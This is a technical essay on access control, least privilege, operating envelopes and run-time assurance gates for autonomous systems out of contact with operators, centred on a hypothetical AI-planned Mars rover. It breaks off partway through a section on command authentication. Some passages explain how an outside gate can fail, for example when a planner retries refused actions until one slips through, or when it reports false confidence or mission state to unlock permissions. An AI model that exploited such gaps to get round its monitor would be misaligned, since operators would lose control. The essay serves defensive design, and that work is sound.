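# Access control, least privilege and audit logging for autonomous AI systems with delayed or disrupted communications

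## How delay and lost contact limit remote control

Autonomous systems are machines that carry out tasks without a person directing each step. Some work where no operator can reach them in time, such as rovers on Mars, spacecraft behind the Moon, underwater vehicles, trucks in remote mines and drones on jammed military networks. People still own these machines, choose their tasks and are responsible for the results. But messages may arrive late, only at certain hours or not at all, and the onboard software has to act in the meantime. That software increasingly includes artificial intelligence (AI), which can choose actions that no operator specified in advance.

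Access control determines who may do what. Least privilege limits a person or program to the authority its present task needs. Audit logging keeps a record for later checking. These well-established security methods were developed on networks where a server answers within a second and an administrator can step in within minutes. The administrator can cancel a leaked password, or stop a misbehaving program and read the log the same day.

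Operators lose those remedies during a contact gap, a period in which they and the system cannot exchange messages in time to affect a decision. Whether there is a gap therefore depends on the decision as much as on the communication link. Even with a perfect link to Mars, operators can choose a rover's route for next week but cannot respond in time to stop a wheel that is sinking into sand now.

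### A rover and some security terms

A hypothetical Mars rover drives, drills into rock and seals the samples in tubes. It carries only a few tubes. An onboard planning program proposes the rover's actions, and a driving team and a science team on Earth send the rover instructions. One morning the rover receives a message with instructions to drive forty metres to an outcrop and drill one sample.

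Authentication checks that a message comes from the team named in it. ECSS's *Space segment operability* (2025), the current European standard on operating uncrewed spacecraft from the ground, defines it as "corroboration that the source of the data received is as claimed". (ECSS, the European Cooperation for Space Standardization, brings together the European Space Agency, national agencies and industry associations.) Authorization comes next, and ECSS defines it as the "right of an authenticated entity to perform a function" or to access certain data. Suppose the science team may choose where to drill but may not move the wheels. A drive command from that team with a valid cryptographic code passes authentication but fails authorization.

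Access control is the component that applies such rules. It compares each request with the permissions on file and allows or refuses it. The rules concern principals, which are people, programs or machines that someone can give authority to and hold to the limits of that authority. The driving team and the rover's own planning program are both principals. A principal's authority is everything it is permitted to bring about, as opposed to what it is technically able to do. For example, the drill motor turns for any program that switches it on, but the planner might have authority to drill only one hole in one rock today.

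The audit log records, in time order, who asked for what, what the access check decided and what the rover then did. The rover's operators can't compare the log with the machine itself, as an investigator on an office network can, because they have only what the rover sends them, hours or days later, over a low-bandwidth link.

### Delay, disruption and denial

Delay is the simplest cause of a contact gap. Signals travel at the speed of light, so the one-way delay is the distance divided by that speed. Blanchet, Eddy and Eubanks (2025), in *IP in Deep Space*, a working draft for the body that writes the Internet's protocols, put it at about 1.3 seconds to the Moon and 4 to 24 minutes to Mars. The upper figure looks slightly high. In *Communication Delays, Disruptions, and Blackouts for Crewed Mars Missions*, McBrayer, Chai and Judd calculated a maximum of about 22 minutes each way, or 44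 for a question and its answer, along four possible crewed trajectories leaving Earth in 2039.

Disruption means that messages get through only in windows. In low Earth orbit the signal itself takes milliseconds, but a ground station can reach a satellite only while it is above the horizon. Thummala, Rice and Falco, in *Why is Space Cybersecurity Unique?*, derive the window from the orbit. If R is the Earth's radius, h the satellite's altitude and T the time of one orbit, then the satellite is visible across an angle ψ on either side of the station, where

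cos ψ = R / (R + h)

and the longest pass lasts about T × ψ/π, with ψ in radians. At an altitude of 400 kilometres an orbit takes about 92 minutes and the best pass lasts about ten. No administrator can lengthen it by changing a setting, though more ground stations would add further passes.

On 6 April 2026, Orion, the capsule carrying the four astronauts of NASA's Artemis II mission, flew behind the Moon, which blocked its radio link to Earth. NASA's *Artemis II Flight Day 6* gives the planned blackout as 6:44 to 7:25 p.m. Eastern time, roughly 40 minutes. Four days later, hot plasma around the capsule interrupted the link again during re-entry, as Eurasia Review's *Spacecraft Cannot Wait For Earth, Their Authority Must Be Decided Before Launch* recounts. Flight controllers had expected both interruptions, but not the one that NASA's *Artemis II Flight Day 9* (2026) describes, when the link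 from the capsule to the ground dropped out during a change of data rate. Astronauts and conventional flight-control systems flew Orion, so these interruptions did not test AI, but the capsule had to keep working without Houston each time.

Mars missions face a longer interruption about every 26 months, when the Sun comes between Earth and Mars and its charged particles garble radio signals. NASA announced that it would have no contact with any of its Mars missions from 29 December 2025 to 16 January 2026. The length of the break depends on how close to the Sun's direction a given radio band still works. McBrayer and colleagues found an average of about 3 days if the link holds to within one degree of the Sun, 12 days at two degrees and 20 at three. Operators hold back commands during this period because a command that arrives incomplete or distorted could cause unintended behaviour (*NASA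 won't give up hope on silent MAVEN Mars probe*, 2026).

Denial is different because someone blocks the messages on purpose, by jamming the radio or flooding the link with junk traffic, and can choose when to do it. Blanchet (2026) points out in *An Architecture for IP in Deep Space* that an attacker who floods a short contact window from beginning to end also prevents any repair in that window, so the harm outlasts the attack. For example, a satellite with one ten-minute pass in every 90-minute orbit is normally out of contact for 80 minutes between passes. Jamming one pass for its full ten minutes joins two of those gaps, so operators can't reach the satellite for 170 minutes.

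A planned silence and a failure can be hard to tell apart from the ground. MAVEN, a NASA orbiter that had studied Mars since 2014, went behind the planet on 6 December 2025 for a routine silence of 20 to 30 minutes, with every subsystem normal. Until its signal was due back, nobody on Earth could have known that anything was wrong. It never resumed normal contact. According to CBS News' *NASA declares end of mission for long-lasting Mars orbiter* (2026), engineers later found fragments of data from that day which showed the craft spinning at 2.7 revolutions per minute, and NASA ended the mission six months after the loss. The loss also affected other missions, because MAVEN had carried about 20% of the traffic between Earth and missions on the Martian surface. NASA had to book extra passes with other orbiters and change the daily plans of two rovers.

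### How long a response takes

Suppose that software on a satellite in low orbit detects an intruder just after the satellite drops below the horizon. The report has to wait for the next pass. People on the ground then study it and prepare a command, and the command waits for a pass of its own. Thummala and colleagues add the three stages up:

response time ≥ one orbit + time to analyse + one orbit

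With a 90-minute orbit and an hour of analysis, that gives 90 + 60 + 90 = 240 minutes, or four hours.

They call this a simple lower bound, which is slightly too strong, because the engineers work while the satellite is orbiting and the formula counts that time twice. For example, the satellite with ten-minute passes goes silent at minute 0, and its next pass opens at minute 80. The engineers receive the report at once and finish their hour of work at minute 140. They send the command when the following pass opens at minute 170, 2 hours and 50 minutes after the satellite went silent. If they need 105 minutes instead of 60, they finish at minute 185, five minutes after that pass has closed, and must wait until minute 260, so 45 more minutes of work delay the response by 90 minutes.

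Real schedules are often worse. The Earth turns beneath the orbit, so a single station misses many orbits, and one of the small satellites that Thummala and colleagues describe has 600 seconds of contact per day. The formula is best used as a planning estimate for a satellite that has contact with one station once per orbit. Even the shorter figure of 2 hours and 50 minutes can be too long to prevent damage, since Thummala and colleagues write that physical harm follows within minutes to hours once a component passes its temperature limits.

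The same reasoning gives a total of 104 minutes for the rover on Mars at its greatest distance, with 22 minutes for the report, an hour for analysis and 22 minutes for the command. This assumes that the link is always open, but rovers return most of their data through a few orbiters, which are in orbits suited to their scientific work and pass over a given rover only briefly. Blanchet and colleagues cite calculated round trips of 30 minutes to 170 hours, or about a week, for various pairings of orbiter and rover over three months of 2024. Signal travel takes less than an hour of the longest round trip, and the rest is waiting.

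### Why logging in fails

A client on a network usually proves its identity by exchanging messages with a server. The client asks to connect, and the server replies with a challenge, which is a random number it has never used before. The client combines that number with a secret key and returns the result. Only a holder of the key can compute the right answer, and because each challenge is new, an eavesdropper cannot reuse an answer recorded from an earlier exchange.

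A login by request, challenge and answer takes three one-way trips, or one and a half round trips. Blanchet counts one and a half to two round trips for Internet connections in which the client must prove its identity and the two sides share no key beforehand. The travel time is a tolerable four to five seconds for the Moon, but for Mars at its farthest it is 66 to 88 minutes before the real work begins, and Blanchet calls such handshakes "stifling" there. A worse problem is that a round trip can be longer than the contact window. If the relay orbiter sinks below the horizon after a rover sends its challenge to Earth, the login is left unfinished. Thummala and colleagues write that travel times of minutes to hours rule out interactive challenge and response, so operators must authorize long stretches of behaviour in advance.

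Each message can instead carry its own proof of authenticity, which the sender computes with keys that both sides have held since before launch. The rover can check each message as soon as it arrives. However, this method lacks the fresh random number, so an attacker who records a valid command may be able to send it again, and the rover needs another way to recognise repeats.

Delay gives only limited protection against attackers. It hinders password guessing, which takes many quick attempts, and ordinary Internet connections time out when replies come late. Christopher Stott, whose company Lonestar Data Holdings sells data storage between the Earth and the Moon, told Via Satellite (*Cybersecurity in Space is Hard; In Cislunar Space, it’s Really Hard*, 2026) that "high latency equals high security". But the time limits he relies on are mostly settings, which engineers lengthen when they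 want their own traffic to cross deep space. Blanchet reports that standard web software worked across simulated delays of minutes, hours and even days after basic configuration changes. An attacker who has stolen a key does not need to guess and may need only one message, while the operators who would have to undo its effects face the full delay.

### Four levels of autonomy

If operators cannot steer a rover, it must operate more autonomously. ECSS defines on-board autonomy as the ability to manage normal or contingency operations for a given period without ground intervention, and it sets out four levels of autonomy for executing normal operations.

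| Level | ECSS's description, in brief | The rover at this level |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | Control from the ground in real time, with limited on-board capability for safety | Operators steer it, and stored commands serve only to keep it safe |
| E2 | Pre-planned operations, which the ground defines and the spacecraft executes | It works through a timed list: drive at 10:00, drill at 13:00 |
| E3 | Adaptive operations on board | It reacts to events: if the wheels slip too much, it stops and runs a stored procedure |
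| E4 | Goal-oriented operations on board | It receives a goal, such as one sample of layered rock this week, and makes and remakes its own plan |

E1 is impossible on Mars. Sam Visner, who chairs a body through which space companies share information about threats, told Via Satellite that nobody drives a Mars rover with a steering wheel. Operators send high-level commands, and an onboard computer works out how to execute them.

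The levels in the table describe how the software gets from instructions to actions, not how much it is permitted to do. A rover at E4 might have authority over only its camera, while a rover at E2 might carry a list that uses up its last sample tube. Operators at E2 can read every action before they send the list, but at E4 they can read only the goal and the limits beforehand, because the software chooses the actions later.

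The ECSS standard also requires missions to be designed for slow responses from the ground. Each mission's designers set a minimum response time in hours, and outside critical phases no situation, normal or faulty, may require the ground to react faster. The spacecraft must also be able to operate normally without contact for a set number of days. For a deep-space mission, this is typically ten days plus the length of the longest solar conjunction. With an 18-day break, like the one that began in December 2025, the total would be 28 days. If the spacecraft lacks the authority or information to continue, it enters a safe state.

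ECSS also requires that the ground be able to switch each autonomous function on and off individually, and that in normal modes a function that has been switched off stay off until the ground turns it on again. The rover's operators can therefore switch off the planner, but that command travels over the same link as every other command and is subject to the same delays and contact gaps. During a gap, the planner keeps whatever authority it had when the gap began, unless its operators arranged beforehand for that authority to end.

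### Planning on Earth and deciding on board

News reports about AI on Mars often fail to distinguish between two arrangements that need very different controls. In one, the AI runs on Earth and writes a plan. For the Perseverance rover's first AI-planned drives, which NASA announced in 2026, a generative AI system proposed waypoints and engineers checked them before transmission. In this arrangement, the AI cannot control the rover directly, however capable it is, and operators can take as long as they like to review its plan.

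In the other arrangement, the software makes its choice on the spot. Eurasia Review gives the example of AEGIS, a program on the Perseverance rover that in 2022 picked rocks for an instrument to examine, under scientific aims that the mission team had specified, without anyone on Earth approving each rock. Any check on such a choice, and the rules that check applies, must already be on the rover.

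A third program on Perseverance, Mars Global Localization, estimates the rover's position from its own images and maps made from orbit, without waiting for Earth. This makes the boundary less clear, because a rule such as "stay inside this corridor" depends on the accuracy of the position that the software compares with the corridor. Thummala and colleagues note more generally that on-board checks use an estimate of the vehicle's state rather than the true state, so anyone who can bias the sensors can also manipulate the security logic. A rover with a wrong position estimate can leave its permitted area and still pass every check.

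### Under water, at sea, underground and on jammed networks

Spacecraft are an extreme case because nobody can physically reach them after launch. Thummala and colleagues contrast them with industrial plants, where staff can shut down, isolate, repair or replace equipment. Physical access also helps investigators, but the operators of an orbiter that has stopped communicating don't have it. After attackers wiped tens of thousands of satellite-internet terminals on the ground in February 2022, responders received damaged units from several countries and read their memory directly.

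Undersea vehicles also have poor communication links. Radio fades within a short distance in seawater, so they communicate by sound, which travels about 1.5 kilometres a second. A message over ten kilometres takes nearly seven seconds, longer than a radio signal takes to reach the Moon and return, and the data rate is low. However, the vehicle usually comes back, so its owners can copy the complete log. Anyone else who finds the vehicle first can also copy the log.

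Ships at sea have much better links. A satellite in geostationary orbit adds about a quarter of a second each way, and outages and low bandwidth are the usual problems. A crew can take the helm, but an uncrewed ship lacks that safeguard, and strangers can board it or feed it false navigation signals. In a mine, the delay is negligible, but rock or a failed network node can cut the signal. Staff can often reach a stalled truck within minutes or hours, though not after a roof fall. An attacker is more likely to be an insider or an intruder on the company's network.

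In military networks, lost contact is a bigger problem than delay. The distances are short, so the delay may be too small to notice, but the opponent chooses when the link fails and will prefer the moment when a human decision matters most. The opponent may also capture the vehicle and examine its keys, permissions and records in a laboratory, with plenty of time to do so. Designers of Mars rovers have little reason to worry about capture.

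## Least privilege for a system that chooses its own actions

Before a contact gap begins, operators have to decide how much authority a rover's planner will have. The usual rule in computer security is least privilege, which says that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) gives this classic statement of the rule as one of eight design principles for computers that many people share. Universities still teach from that list (Levchenko, 2017, *Principles*).

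The main reason for least privilege is to limit damage, since a program cannot misuse a privilege it lacks. It also helps investigators, who need to examine only the programs that held a misused privilege. This matters a great deal when all the evidence has to arrive over a slow link from Mars.

### What counts as a privilege

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) surveys recent work on software agents that run on language models and use tools such as e-mail and purchasing services. Its vocabulary also fits a rover. "Tool availability" means only that the agent is technically able to use a tool. A rover's planner might have "seal tube" in its list of functions because engineers wrote one list for the whole mission, even though today's task involves no sample.

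An approval is narrower than a grant. It is a person's explicit confirmation of one sensitive operation, or of an addition to an existing grant. If the science team approves drilling into one rock and that rock turns out to be too hard, the planner has no permission to drill into the rock beside it.

One tool call can have several effects, so shortening the list of tools, as designers sometimes do, is not enough to achieve least privilege. Removing "seal tube" from the list does not stop the system from sealing tubes if "collect sample" seals one as its last step.

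### Why an AI planner strains the rule

Engineers can list everything a conventional program accesses by reading its code, but they can't do this for a system that makes its own plans, because different plans for the same goal need different permissions.

Zhou and Zhang give the example of an assistant that has to write a report from approved records. It can produce a good enough report either by processing the records on its own machine or by retrieving a larger dataset and sending it to an outside analysis service. The second plan needs every permission it uses, so an engineer who trims unused permissions would find nothing to remove, even though the goal never required sending data outside. Similarly, a rover might find layered rock at a nearby outcrop on surveyed ground, or at a larger one beyond a slope that nobody has checked.

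Zhou and Zhang therefore apply least privilege to the choice of plan. The planner should look for a plan π such that

π ∈ Π_q(g) and A(π) ⊆ G

Here Π_q(g) is the set of plans that achieve goal g to at least quality q, A(π) is the set of permissions that plan π needs, and G is the set of permissions the planner already holds. If no plan qualifies, the system can request broader permissions, propose a lesser result or ask for clarification. On Mars, each option normally means waiting for Earth, unless the team said beforehand which lesser results it would accept.

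People also grant the authority before the plan is complete. Nobody knows whether the rock is layered until the rover photographs it up close. Zhou and Zhang suggest authorizing limited exploration first and treating any expansion as a separate request. The rover's team could authorize driving and photography on Monday, then drilling on Tuesday after looking at the pictures, but this would require at least one extra exchange with Earth.

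The planner may use information it gathers along the way to choose its actions, but not to expand its authority. For example, a new hazard map can change the rover's route within its permitted corridor, but it can't widen the corridor.

### The temptation to grant too much

Someone in an office who lacks a permission can phone for it and get it in a few minutes, but a rover may lose a day waiting. *NASA's Perseverance Now Autonomously Pinpoints Its Location on Mars* (Jet Propulsion Laboratory, 2026) describes how the rover used to stop when it was unsure of its position, send a panorama to Earth and wait for people to match it with orbital images, which could take a day or more. A designer who foresees such delays has an obvious reason to grant extra permissions just in case.

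Operating experience also favors broad permissions, because everyone notices when a permission that is too narrow stops the rover, while one that is too broad usually has no visible effect until a fault triggers its misuse or an intruder exploits it. Zhou and Zhang note that a normal run can leave excess access unused, so a hundred successful drives do not show that the permissions were tight. Testers have to look for the excess deliberately, by giving the rover's twin on Earth proposals that it should refuse.

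### Dividing the work

If one program holds every privilege, a flaw anywhere in it endangers the whole rover. SPARTA's *Access Restrictions for Change*, part of the Aerospace Corporation's catalogue of attacks on spacecraft and defences against them, recommends giving each process only the access that its function needs, so that an intruder in one process cannot easily move to the next. For the hypothetical rover, the division might look like this:

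| Principal | May | May not |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | Read images and status data; propose actions | Command any motor, drill or radio |
| Driving program | Turn the wheels along a route that the gate has passed | Move the arm |
| Sampling program | Move the arm and use the drill and tubes, for steps that the gate has passed | Turn the wheels |
| Position program | Estimate where the rover is | Propose or start an action |
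| Gate | Refuse an action, or stop one and start a safe fallback | Change the limits that it applies |

This division fails if the planner can give the other programs orders that nothing checks, because it then has their combined authority.

Separate limits can also add up to more than the operators intended. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent that has permission to buy one item and delegates that permission to two other agents. Each stays within its limit, but together they buy two items. On the rover, the driving and sampling programs might each have permission to use 30% of the battery's charge when only 40% is available. One shared record of the remaining charge prevents this if each program checks the record and reserves its share in a single indivisible step.

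### Writing the operating envelope

The operating envelope sets the limits within which the system may decide for itself. Eurasia Review suggests that it cover the permitted area or trajectory, permitted classes of action, scientific priorities, resource reserves that the system must not touch, conditions for recovering from a problem locally, and decisions that need new approval. The software must be able to check each limit on board, so a limit should be written as "keep the rover's tilt below 20 degrees" rather than "avoid dangerous slopes".

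Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults calls for listing what the system may do and refusing everything else. If a rover's engineers leave a harmless action off this list, the rover refuses it and they find out the next day. If they list prohibited actions instead and miss a harmful one, the rover can carry it out, and the omission may go unnoticed in normal use.

Permissions should also depend on the state of the mission. For example, the rover can reasonably drill when it is stationary on level ground, but not while it is moving. SPARTA's *Masquerading as an authorized entity in order to gain access/Insider Threat* calls for access rules that account for mission state and location, and for a policy that links each operator and ground station to particular kinds of command in particular phases. The mission's team should test that policy in a simulator. The rules should become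 stricter during a fault or an unscheduled contact. Information about the mission's state must come from outside the planner, because otherwise the planner could give itself permission to drill by reporting that the drilling phase had begun.

SPARTA requires two independent cryptographic approvals for commands with unrecoverable consequences. This applies separation of privilege, another principle from 1975, so that a single mistake, deception or stolen key is not enough to authorize such a command. The rover's team can give both approvals in advance for one narrowly defined action, such as sealing one tube at one outcrop.

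### A gate outside the planner

The planner can't enforce its own envelope, because a fault in the planner could also disable the enforcement. The gate, a separate component between the planner and the motors, enforces it by comparing each proposed action with the envelope and the rover's current state. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation requires such a check on every access, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. SPARTA adds that the mechanism must resist tampering and run isolated from the flight software that operators can modify.

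The gate should be small, because people have to find its flaws by reading the code line by line. Ordinary use seldom involves forbidden actions, so it does not reveal those flaws. People can check a few simple rules this way, but not a large AI model.

Control engineers use a related design called run-time assurance, in which simple, verified code overrides a complex controller that nobody can fully verify. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a May 2016 case in which a student pilot in an F-16 fighter lost consciousness during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor, watching from another aircraft with a working radio, called three times for the student to recover. At about the third call, an automatic system rolled the wings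 level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The unverified controller was a person, but the mechanism would have worked the same way with an AI.

A run-time assurance system has a monitor and a backup controller. The monitor lets the main controller's commands through while they are safe, and otherwise the backup replaces or modifies them. The monitor has to look ahead, because a vehicle can be within its limits now and already certain to break them. Consider a driverless mine truck approaching an edge at speed v. If the distance to the edge is d and the brakes can slow the truck at rate a, it can stop in time only if

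v² ≤ 2ad

If a truck is 36 metres from the edge and can brake at 2 metres per second squared, its speed limit is 12 metres per second. At 15 metres per second, it has not yet crossed the edge but can no longer avoid crossing it.

A rover moves too slowly for braking to matter much, but its battery raises the same problem. A drive might leave enough charge for the afternoon but too little to heat the electronics overnight. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) extends the look-ahead check in this direction by testing whether, after a command, the vehicle could still reach the remaining checkpoints within its remaining budget.

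Engineers can verify the monitor and the backup without understanding the planner, and they can replace the planner without repeating that work. However, they must then rely on the monitor and the backup to work correctly. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original version of this design, called Simplex, protects only against faults in the complex controller. The safety controller and the module that switches to it must both run correctly in every control cycle. Hobbs and colleagues also warn that run-time assurance should add to confidence in the main controller, not replace it.

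Most spacecraft already have a crude form of run-time assurance. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (2025) cites "safe mode", in which a spacecraft with a fault charges its solar panels and tries to contact the ground. The program's engineers developed finer interventions that correct an unsafe command and let the spacecraft continue its mission.

### How a gate fails

Many AI planners respond to a refusal by proposing something else. Suppose a gate judges each proposal with a statistical test that wrongly passes 5% of unsafe actions. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, calculate what happens when a planner keeps trying. If each test errs with probability α, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k unsafe proposals gets through is

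1 − (1 − α)^k

If α is 5%, the probability is 40% after ten attempts and 92% after fifty. This can happen even if the planner has no hostile intent. The increase is smaller if the gate tends to make the same error each time, but designers cannot count on that.

Wan and colleagues propose that the gate compute the full set of safe actions from its own estimate of the state, using a deterministic calculation, so that repeated attempts do not improve the planner's chance of getting an action approved. The gate must also ignore the planner's assurances, because a rule that skips the check whenever the planner reports high confidence lets a faulty planner switch the check off.

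Wrong or ambiguous sensor readings are harder to deal with. Imagine that firm ground and a thin crust over soft sand look the same to the rover's cameras. Driving is safe on the firm ground and could trap the rover on the crust. Wan and colleagues prove that any gate in such a position obeys

α + β + δ ≥ 1

Here α is the highest acceptable chance of passing an unsafe action on the crust, and β is the highest acceptable chance of refusing the safe drive on firm ground. The value δ measures how well the readings separate the two cases, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). If the readings are identical in both cases (δ = 0), any gate that refuses no more than 10% of safe drives will pass at least 90% of unsafe ones. If δ is 0.6, any such gate will still pass at least 30%.

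Wan and colleagues identify three solutions. Designers can rule out the dangerous case in advance, for example by permitting drives only where a survey has found no sand. The gate can allow only actions that are safe in both cases. If there are none, it can hand over control to a fallback that engineers have verified separately. The mathematics also assumes that the fallback works and that the planner has no other path to the motors.

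Gates can also fail in more ordinary ways. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) lists incomplete coverage, stale information and wrong thresholds among the faults of monitors, and asks designers to specify how each monitor behaves when it fails. The rover, for example, should treat a position estimate that is too old as missing. Hobbs and colleagues add that a safety guarantee becomes invalid when the real vehicle differs significantly from the model it is based on.

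### AEGIS, a narrow grant on Mars

AEGIS, the rock-picking program on the Perseverance rover, is a working example of such a design. Rovers often finish a drive with hours of light and power left, before scientists on Earth have the pictures they need to choose targets. AEGIS takes a picture, finds the outlines of rocks and discards any rocks that are unsafe or out of range. It ranks the rest against a profile that scientists have set and points an instrument at the best one. *Space AI* (2025) describes this as a safe, bounded extension of the science plan.

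The instrument's laser can turn rock into plasma, so the program's limits matter. *AEGIS Autonomous Targeting for the SuperCam Instrument* (Francis, Estlin and colleagues, 2024) describes two layers of checks. AEGIS itself excludes targets too close to the Sun, which could damage the instrument, and targets where the beam would hit the rover. The rover's flight software then checks every command separately and denies unsafe ones. According to JPL, no AEGIS command on Perseverance had triggered this outer layer by May 2026. That is good evidence that the program's own checks work, but little evidence about the outer layer, which AEGIS has never tested on Mars.

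The program's authority grew in stages. *Automating Science on Mars* (Francis and Estlin, 2018) describes months of trials after the software was installed on the older rover Curiosity in October 2015. The software at first only processed images and selected targets, and it could point and fire the instrument only at the end of the trials. Routine use began in May 2016.

In its first year on Curiosity, AEGIS hit the kind of material scientists wanted more than 93% of the time, compared with about 24% for blind aiming. JPL reports more than 86% for AEGIS over roughly four years, compared with less than 20% for blind aiming. *AI for Science in Space* (2026) notes that the 93% measures how often AEGIS hit the requested material, not the accuracy of discoveries. Blind aiming is also a weak baseline. A fair comparison with human experts would give them the same images and the same time to decide.

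By 11 May 2026, AEGIS had selected 596 targets on Curiosity and 293 on Perseverance. Along one 2.44-kilometre stretch of Perseverance's route, it chose half of the 112 rocks and soils that the laser measured, and the human team chose the other half. It sometimes picks loose soil where rocks are scarce. Once, with the Sun in the picture, it found no usable target. Such errors do little harm, because the worst result is an uninteresting or missing measurement.

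### A mandate for the rover

The hypothetical rover needs wider authority than AEGIS because it also drives and uses up sample tubes. Its operators can put the grant and the operating envelope into one document, called a mandate. The numbers in this mandate are illustrative.

| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Goal | Collect one core of layered rock from the outcrop 400 metres to the east |
| Area | Stay in a corridor 100 metres wide that the driving team has checked; every position that the rover might be in must lie inside it |
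| Actions | Take images; fire the laser at rocks within 7 metres; drive up to 150 metres a day; drill and seal one core at the outcrop |
| Reserves | Keep the battery's predicted charge at next dawn above 40%; keep every tube except one; keep storage free for the audit log |
| Conditions | Drive only in daylight with the arm folded; drill only with the wheels stopped and the tilt below 10 degrees; after a fault, only take images, run heaters and communicate |
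| Lost position | Stop when the range of possible positions reaches the corridor's edge; find the position from images; continue once the whole range is inside |
| Unplanned observations | Use cameras and laser for up to 30 minutes and 5% of the battery's capacity a day, without driving and within the other limits |
| Refusals | After three refusals of the same step, stop and report |
| Reserved for people | Leaving the corridor, drilling other rock, using a second tube or any reserve, changing this mandate |
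| Approval | The driving and science teams both sign, because drilling and sealing are irreversible |
| End | The mandate expires after seven days |
| Anything else | Refuse |

### Three hard cases

Small errors in a rover's estimated position add up as it drives, and JPL reports that Perseverance's estimate could be off by as much as 35 metres after a long drive. The gate has to allow for the worst case, so if a corridor extends 50 metres either side of its centre line, the estimated position must stay within 15 metres of that line. Mars Global Localization, which Perseverance has used since February 2026, cuts the error to about 25 centimetres, which makes almost the whole corridor usable without changing the envelope.

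The mandate lets the rover resume its route once it has determined that it is inside the corridor. As Eurasia Review puts it, recovering its bearings does not give a machine permission to enlarge its goals. But if the rover finds that it is already outside, every drive starts in a forbidden area, so the gate refuses even the drive back and the rover is stuck until the next contact. The mandate needs another rule for this case, perhaps one that lets the rover retrace its tracks for up to 50 metres.

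The position itself also needs checking. Perseverance runs the calculation several times on a fast commercial processor, and one of its main computers confirms that the results match. During testing, this comparison exposed damage to about 25 bits of memory, which had shifted the answer by a millimetre. Repeating the calculation catches such faults but would not catch an error in the orbital map, which would produce the same wrong answer every time.

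In the next case, the cameras show frost at sunrise on a rock 20 metres north of the corridor, and it will be gone within an hour. The planner may photograph it under the rule for unplanned observations, but the laser cannot reach it and the gate blocks the rover from driving closer. The team can approve a visit if the frost returns the next morning; otherwise, the mission has lost a measurement of its chemistry. Eurasia Review recommends authorizing predictable classes of such opportunities in advance, along with the resources they would use. A team that expected frost could have included a short detour over ground it had checked.

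Two permitted actions can also be harmful together. AEGIS might choose a rock with a clear line of sight, and the rover's arm might then move into the laser's path. Both actions were safe when the software checked them. According to Francis and colleagues, AEGIS therefore checks again just before the measurement and drops the target if the arm or the rover has moved. Saltzer and Schroeder had already urged scepticism about saving time by remembering the result of an earlier check.

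Energy can cause the same problem. Suppose the battery would be at 75% at the next dawn if the rover did nothing, and driving and drilling each use 20% of its capacity. Either one alone leaves 55%, but both together leave 35%, which is below the reserve. The gate has to subtract the drive's 20% before it considers the drilling.

Designers can't list every bad combination, since 20 types of action make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. Limits on the result, such as the charge left at dawn, cover many combinations at once, but they still depend on the gate's model of the rover. A gate whose model omits the heat from the drill will not catch a combination that overheats the arm. *Modeling Considerations for Developing Deep Space Autonomous Spacecraft and Simulators* (Agia, Casadesus Vila and colleagues, 2024) warns that simple onboard models which leave out effects between subsystems may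 make an autonomous spacecraft less effective, while complete models may be too demanding for its computer.

### Do narrow permissions defeat the mission?

Planners cannot list in advance what an exploration mission will discover, and Eurasia Review warns that permissions can be so narrow that "the safeguards defeat the mission". For example, a rover that stops whenever it encounters something unexpected is safe but not very useful.

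AEGIS is evidence against part of this objection. After it was introduced, Curiosity's average rate rose from 255 laser shots per Martian day to 311, an increase of about 22%. One of the targets AEGIS chose had the highest chlorine concentration the instrument had ever measured. AEGIS had no authority to pursue the finding, but scientists followed it up. This is an easy case, though, because the measurements use few resources and scientists can describe in advance the kind of rock they want. If its target profile favours pale bedrock, AEGIS may pass over a dark rock that would have interested a geologist.

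Operators can also widen an envelope as evidence accumulates. Maimone, Verma and colleagues (2026) report that Perseverance drove with increased tolerances for tilt and wheel slip during its climb over the rim of Jezero Crater, between September 2024 and December 2025. To know when such a change is worthwhile, a team needs to track what its limits prevent the system from doing. Eurasia Review suggests that tests measure missed opportunities as well as avoidable damage.

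The objection is strongest for unpredictable opportunities that won't come back. It is weakest for irreversible actions, where a wrong choice can do more harm than a missed opportunity. This favours giving the system broad permission to observe, with strict limits on any action that uses up a sample tube or risks the vehicle. How broad that permission should be depends on the mission. Perseverance has worked on Mars for more than five years and can usually lose a day without much harm. For a lander with a three-day battery, a lost day is a third of the mission, so its operators have good reason to accept more risk.

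## Who may change the system: commands, software and keys

The hypothetical rover's planner may drill one core, but only people may change the mandate that sets this limit. Authority to change the rules is more dangerous than authority to act, because one change affects every later action. If the planner could raise the gate's tilt limit from 10 degrees to 40, it could get almost any later drive approved, whereas misusing its drill can spoil a sample.

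SPARTA therefore asks operators to restrict who may change a spacecraft in operation, to make changes only in controlled windows and to review those permissions regularly. For the rover, the permissions might look like this:

| What changes | What a bad change could do | Who may change it |
|---|---|---|
| Daily plan | Waste a day or a sample tube | Driving and science teams, within the mandate |
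| Limits in the gate | Allow drives that the gate used to refuse | A safety engineer, with the mission manager's approval |
| Flight software | Stop the rover from starting | The software team, after a separate team has tested it |
| Planner's model weights | Change the planner's choices under the same permissions | The AI team, after a separate team has tested them |
| Keys | Lock out the operators or let in a thief | Two key officers who do not plan drives |
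| Log settings | Hide later misuse | The operations team, with an auditor's approval |

Model weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine an AI model's output. If they are replaced, the gate still limits the damage the new weights can do, but test results for the old weights no longer apply.

The table follows the principle of separation of duties, which divides a task so that nobody can complete it alone. This division works only if the people are independent of each other. One engineer with two passwords provides no separation, and neither does a manager who approves whatever the engineer sends.

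A low-level command can also bypass the whole table. Spacecraft commonly accept a command that writes a value directly to a memory address, and anyone allowed to send it can change limits, keys and log settings. Two of the three spacecraft losses described below began when such a command wrote to the wrong address.

### How the rover checks a command

The proof of authenticity that travels with each command to Mars is usually a short code, or tag, which the sender computes from the command, a sequence number n and a secret key K that the rover also holds:

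tag = MAC(K, n, command)

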